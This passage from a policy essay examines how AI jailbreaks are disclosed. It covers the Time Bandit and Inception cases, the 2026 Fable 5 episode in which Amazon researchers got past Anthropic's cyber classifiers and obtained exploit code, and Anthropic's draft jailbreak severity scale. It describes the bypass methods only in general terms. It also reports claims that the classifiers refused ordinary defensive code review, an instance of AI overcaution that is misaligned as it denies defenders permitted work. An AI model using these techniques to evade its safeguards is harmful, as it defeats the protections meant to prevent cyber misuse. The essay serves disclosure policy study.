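On the form, the researcher would answer that the flaw had not yet caused harm but that a malicious person could use it. They would send the report to OpenAI and CERT/CC, and also to Google if they had obtained some material from Gemini, as Kuszmar had. CERT/CC's published note on Time Bandit covered only ChatGPT.

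The researcher could leave Bugcrowd off the list of recipients. This would partly address Kuszmar's objection to giving the material to a third party, but OpenAI might still use Bugcrowd to process what it received.

OpenAI would also reliably hear about a flaw earlier and could start work sooner, but the publication date would depend on the length of the embargo. If Kuszmar had filed with CERT/CC on 30 November instead of in December, the 45-day embargo would have ended on 14 January, 16 days before the note appeared. A 90-day embargo, which is common in safe-harbor rules, would have lasted until the end of February.

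OpenAI could no longer dismiss the report just because it concerned model safety, and the researcher could appeal a rejection on other grounds. But Kuszmar's complaint was that he couldn't get anyone at OpenAI to take his report, and the appeal process described by Cattell and colleagues starts with a rejection. Unless the rules also treated a missed deadline as a rejection, an unanswered report could go unresolved indefinitely. CERT/CC already publishes even when a vendor doesn't reply, which would help someone in his position more than the appeal panel would.

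Finally, Cattell and colleagues want the samples from accepted reports kept and rerun at intervals after a fix, because a flaw fixed in one version of a model can return in the next. In the Time Bandit case, the public learned that the "mitigated" jailbreak still worked because BleepingComputer's staff happened to try it again.

### Cost, abuse and leaks

All of this would take staff time, and the British agencies warned that sorting and managing reports could be expensive. FLARE-AI might add to the work, since one poor report could reach dozens of inboxes. Its designers expect standard fields to make sorting faster, and Cattell and colleagues expect companies and finders to settle most cases without the panel. Both are plausible, but nobody has yet shown that the time saved would outweigh the extra work. Longpre and colleagues leave the effect on reporting rates and sorting time to future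 research, and acknowledge that small developers may struggle to connect to the system.

Companies may also worry about liability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from legal scholars that written records of a model's risks could later help people sue the developer for negligence. A company with that worry has a reason not to acknowledge reports, even if they take little work to process. A coordinator with a fixed publication date is most useful in these cases, where voluntary channels are weakest.

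Critics of safe harbor fear that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on conduct, so a person who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose it and might have to justify their actions in court. This answer works well for lawsuits but less well for account suspensions, because a company has to decide whether to cut someone off while they may still be collecting weapons instructions. If the company later finds that they acted in bad faith, they will still have any instructions they collected.

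To address this difficulty, the paper suggests that universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and answer for any misuse. An independent researcher such as Kuszmar might have no institution to vouch for him, and would then have to rely on the appeal after a suspension.

The danger of leaks is harder to dismiss. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues concede that collecting flaws in one place creates a target for attackers. They reduce the risk by not storing reports, but every recipient still holds a copy, so if a report goes to ten organizations, one careless recipient could leak it. Keeping samples for repeated testing adds another store of dangerous material.

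A disclosure system should quickly tell companies whose models might be affected that a jailbreak exists and roughly how it works, but share the full prompts and answers only with the people who need them to test a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar rule for nondisclosure agreements. It would keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. CERT/CC's note on Inception already takes this approach, describing the nested fictional scenarios without printing the prompts.

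## Where the two sides part, and what later cases show

Even with a well-run coordinator, the companies and the reformers would disagree about whether a report can lead to a fix, how to judge a jailbreak's severity, and who should hear about it first. All three questions came up in June 2026, when a report about one of Anthropic's models led the US government to intervene and the company to withdraw two models worldwide.

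### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners in a defensive program called Project Glasswing, and released Fable 5 to the general public with safety classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity work.

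Amazon, a Glasswing partner and one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested those safeguards within days. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June to White House officials and then to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next evening the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals, even those inside the United States, access to either model without the department's approval. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

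The administration holds Anthropic responsible. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official describes hours of failed talks on the Friday, and a source familiar with the government's thinking blames a "lack of seriousness" at the company.

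Anthropic's side told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. that day, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without explaining it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic also denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because Anthropic clearly resisted withdrawing the models and thought the finding minor, which officials could easily have taken as a refusal to fix the issue.

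The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the controls. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, Semafor, 2026) cites a source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, add that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The episode is therefore a poor guide to how a government would treat a jailbreak report from a company it trusted.

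Katie Moussouris, who co-authored the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, thought the report described no real bypass. Anthropic had asked for her opinion of it, and she told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but would repair it. The researchers then turned its output by hand into scripts that tested the repairs. She argues that defenders do this every day, and that a model that couldn't help them would be worse at its most valuable security task.

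Moussouris's description leaves out the exploit code that Anthropic later acknowledged. The difference may be small, since one way to test a fix is to attack the original flaw and see whether the attack still works. Fable 5 did something its classifiers were supposed to stop, so this was a bypass in that sense. Her stronger point is that the classifiers were blocking ordinary defensive work.

### Whether a report can lead to a fix

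OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its bounty partly because it doesn't regard them as discrete bugs with direct fixes. But Anthropic had a fix for this one in under three weeks. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

A US official says in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, found Anthropic's early changes inadequate. The company made more changes, and various agency heads gradually approved them. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

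This fix was much better documented than the one for Time Bandit, which OpenAI had reportedly "mitigated" while the jailbreak still worked. Anthropic gave a success rate, and CAISI, a government body, tested the result. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* slightly overstates CAISI's role by crediting it with verifying the 99% figure. Anthropic wrote only that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

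However, Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, without saying how many more. Before the fix, Moussouris wrote that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complains that routine coding and debugging is what defenders do all day. She was wrong if she meant that Anthropic couldn't block the technique, but right that blocking it would make the model less useful to defenders.

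The fix may also keep little from attackers. Anthropic found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and Opus 4.8 now answers when the new classifier blocks a request. Someone repeating Amazon's test might therefore get much the same help as before. The classifier would matter more if the same technique could also draw out abilities that only Fable 5 has, but Anthropic says Amazon's report showed no such abilities.

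The 99% figure applies to one technique, so it is weak evidence about jailbreaks in general. Resilient Cyber describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof rules out a perfect defense, but a company can still make attacks slower and more expensive.

The effort needed to find a jailbreak varies from month to month. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that in January 2026 one of Anthropic's defenses withstood more than 1,700 hours of attacks without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. In April the UK's AI Security Institute found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The institute also jailbroke Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and for longer agent tasks within days.

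OpenAI's point about the underlying weakness therefore holds, but a developer can still block a specific technique and test whether the block works. Anthropic's fix was fast, but the company had its two most powerful models offline and engineers in Washington working on the problem. An independent researcher's report is unlikely to get that kind of attention.

### How to judge severity

Anthropic judged the bypass by what it produced. Every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit code, including Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) describes an open letter against the controls in which about 100 security professionals made a similar argument. They wrote that several other models, including a Chinese one, could review code for flaws in much the same way.

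Officials were more concerned about the abilities that the safeguards blocked. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks argued that a bypass allowing someone to operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose a comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos. This would be a good argument if Amazon's technique, or an extension of it, could unlock the model's most dangerous abilities, but nobody has published evidence that it could.

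In July Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for settling such disputes, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for expert-level output, or output that significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
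- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets full marks, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

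The sum of the scores places the jailbreak on one of five levels, from CJS-0 ("Informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 ("Critical"). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the result, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates the zero rule with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could have, the jailbreak would have been severe. If a jailbroken model found it today, the jailbreak would rate only CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell and the attacker would gain nothing.

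By this standard, Amazon's finding would probably be rated CJS-0, the lowest level on Anthropic's scale, because Anthropic's tests showed that other models could do the same. Yet the report led to Anthropic's models being taken offline. The logic of the rule is sound, but Anthropic both wrote it and benefits from it.

The zero rule could also cause problems when many models share a flaw. Kuszmar's Inception jailbreak worked on eight chatbots. The draft doesn't specify whether an attacker's existing tools include other companies' jailbroken models. If they do, each of the eight companies could point to the other seven and call its own flaw informational.

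Time Bandit shows how much information it takes to score a jailbreak on the scale. The table below is only an illustration, and no one, including Anthropic, has published a score for Time Bandit. The nuclear and weapons material doesn't count because the scale covers only cyber misuse.

| Axis | What the public record supports for Time Bandit |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | Unknown. BleepingComputer reports that the jailbreak yielded material on malware, but not whether it was better than what attackers could already get in late 2024. A zero would end the scoring. |
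| Breadth | More than one task, probably. CERT/CC warned of both malware and phishing emails, but did not count the attacks it could support. |
| Ease of weaponization | The prompting was easy: CERT/CC used ordinary prompts and succeeded several times in a row. How much work the output needed before it was usable is unknown. |
| Discoverability | Low while Kuszmar and the few people he told kept it to themselves, and higher once CERT/CC and the press had described it. |

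A total would be guesswork, but the last row suggests a drawback to publishing on a fixed date. Time Bandit still worked when CERT/CC released its note, so on this scale the note would have made the flaw more severe. That drawback has to be weighed against the pressure a deadline puts on a company that doesn't reply.

Resilient Cyber's main criticism is that the scale doesn't account for where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent with access to a company's production systems than in a customer service chatbot. The newsletter compares the draft to CVSS, the standard severity score for software vulnerabilities, which has a similar gap, and notes that US federal agencies no longer set patching deadlines by CVSS scores. It also argues that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility, and that users could have to translate between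 rival scales. Its author would prefer that the work become part of AIVSS, a broader scoring project of the nonprofit OWASP, but is a founding member of that project.

CNAS proposed a different test a few days before Anthropic announced its own. It also has four axes, including "depth", which separates jailbreaks that work for a single exchange from those that keep working through long agent tasks. CNAS's test isn't limited to cyber misuse either, so it could cover everything Time Bandit produced. Neither test has become a standard. Anthropic drafted its test with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, but still described it as an early draft in late November 2026. There is no public sign that anyone has adopted or revised it.

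### Who should hear first

Amazon probably told Anthropic before it told the government, but not long before. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" and then describe Jassy's conversations with officials, but they don't date the notice. Three days before their article, Kahn had called it unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. Moussouris's account implies that Anthropic had the report before the controls arrived on 12 June, but not necessarily before Jassy spoke to officials on the 11th. Amazon tested Fable 5 after its release on 9 June, so Anthropic could have heard at most about two days before officials did. In the Time Bandit case, OpenAI had 45 days between CERT/CC's notice and publication.

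Amazon may not have thought it was bypassing Anthropic. Nolan cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied this, saying only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. Jassy was also one of several technology leaders who raised concerns, according to *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), a Reuters report in Arab News, and Axios counted calls from at least five other companies.

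Kuszmar approached CISA and the FBI about a jailbreak that produced weapons material, and got no help. Jassy, by contrast, reached the treasury secretary within a day with a finding that other models could reproduce. Officials had become much more worried about AI by 2026, which explains some of the difference, but Jassy also had access to people an independent researcher could not have called.

Telling the government early is reasonable when a flaw could cause serious harm and the developer may play it down. But in June, officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to test the claim, so the dispute went straight to cabinet level. A neutral coordinator could have reproduced the bypass on several models and reported what it found. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to do this through a standing process, which would also authorize publication. Requiring authorization would be a large change from CERT/CC's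 practice, because a finder could no longer count on a publication deadline. The heavy response to Amazon's report may also make companies more cautious about what they share. Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the controls could discourage AI developers from being open with the government.

Anthropic has since promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks. It also opened a HackerOne program for reporting potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and said it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start deploying preliminary defenses as soon as it confirms the severity.

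A monitored channel would have helped Kuszmar, who had difficulty reaching anyone. But Anthropic's announcements mention neither payment nor a deadline for replying to the finder, and this program covers only one kind of misuse of one model. Someone who shared Kuszmar's objection to Bugcrowd might also object to HackerOne, another commercial third party.

People also make jailbreak claims outside any reporting program. Resilient Cyber reports that Pliny the Liberator, a popular jailbreaker, claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards, but it doesn't report whether Anthropic received the details. A developer needs those details to check the claim or prepare a fix. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and that it considered the jailbreaks reported so far minor.
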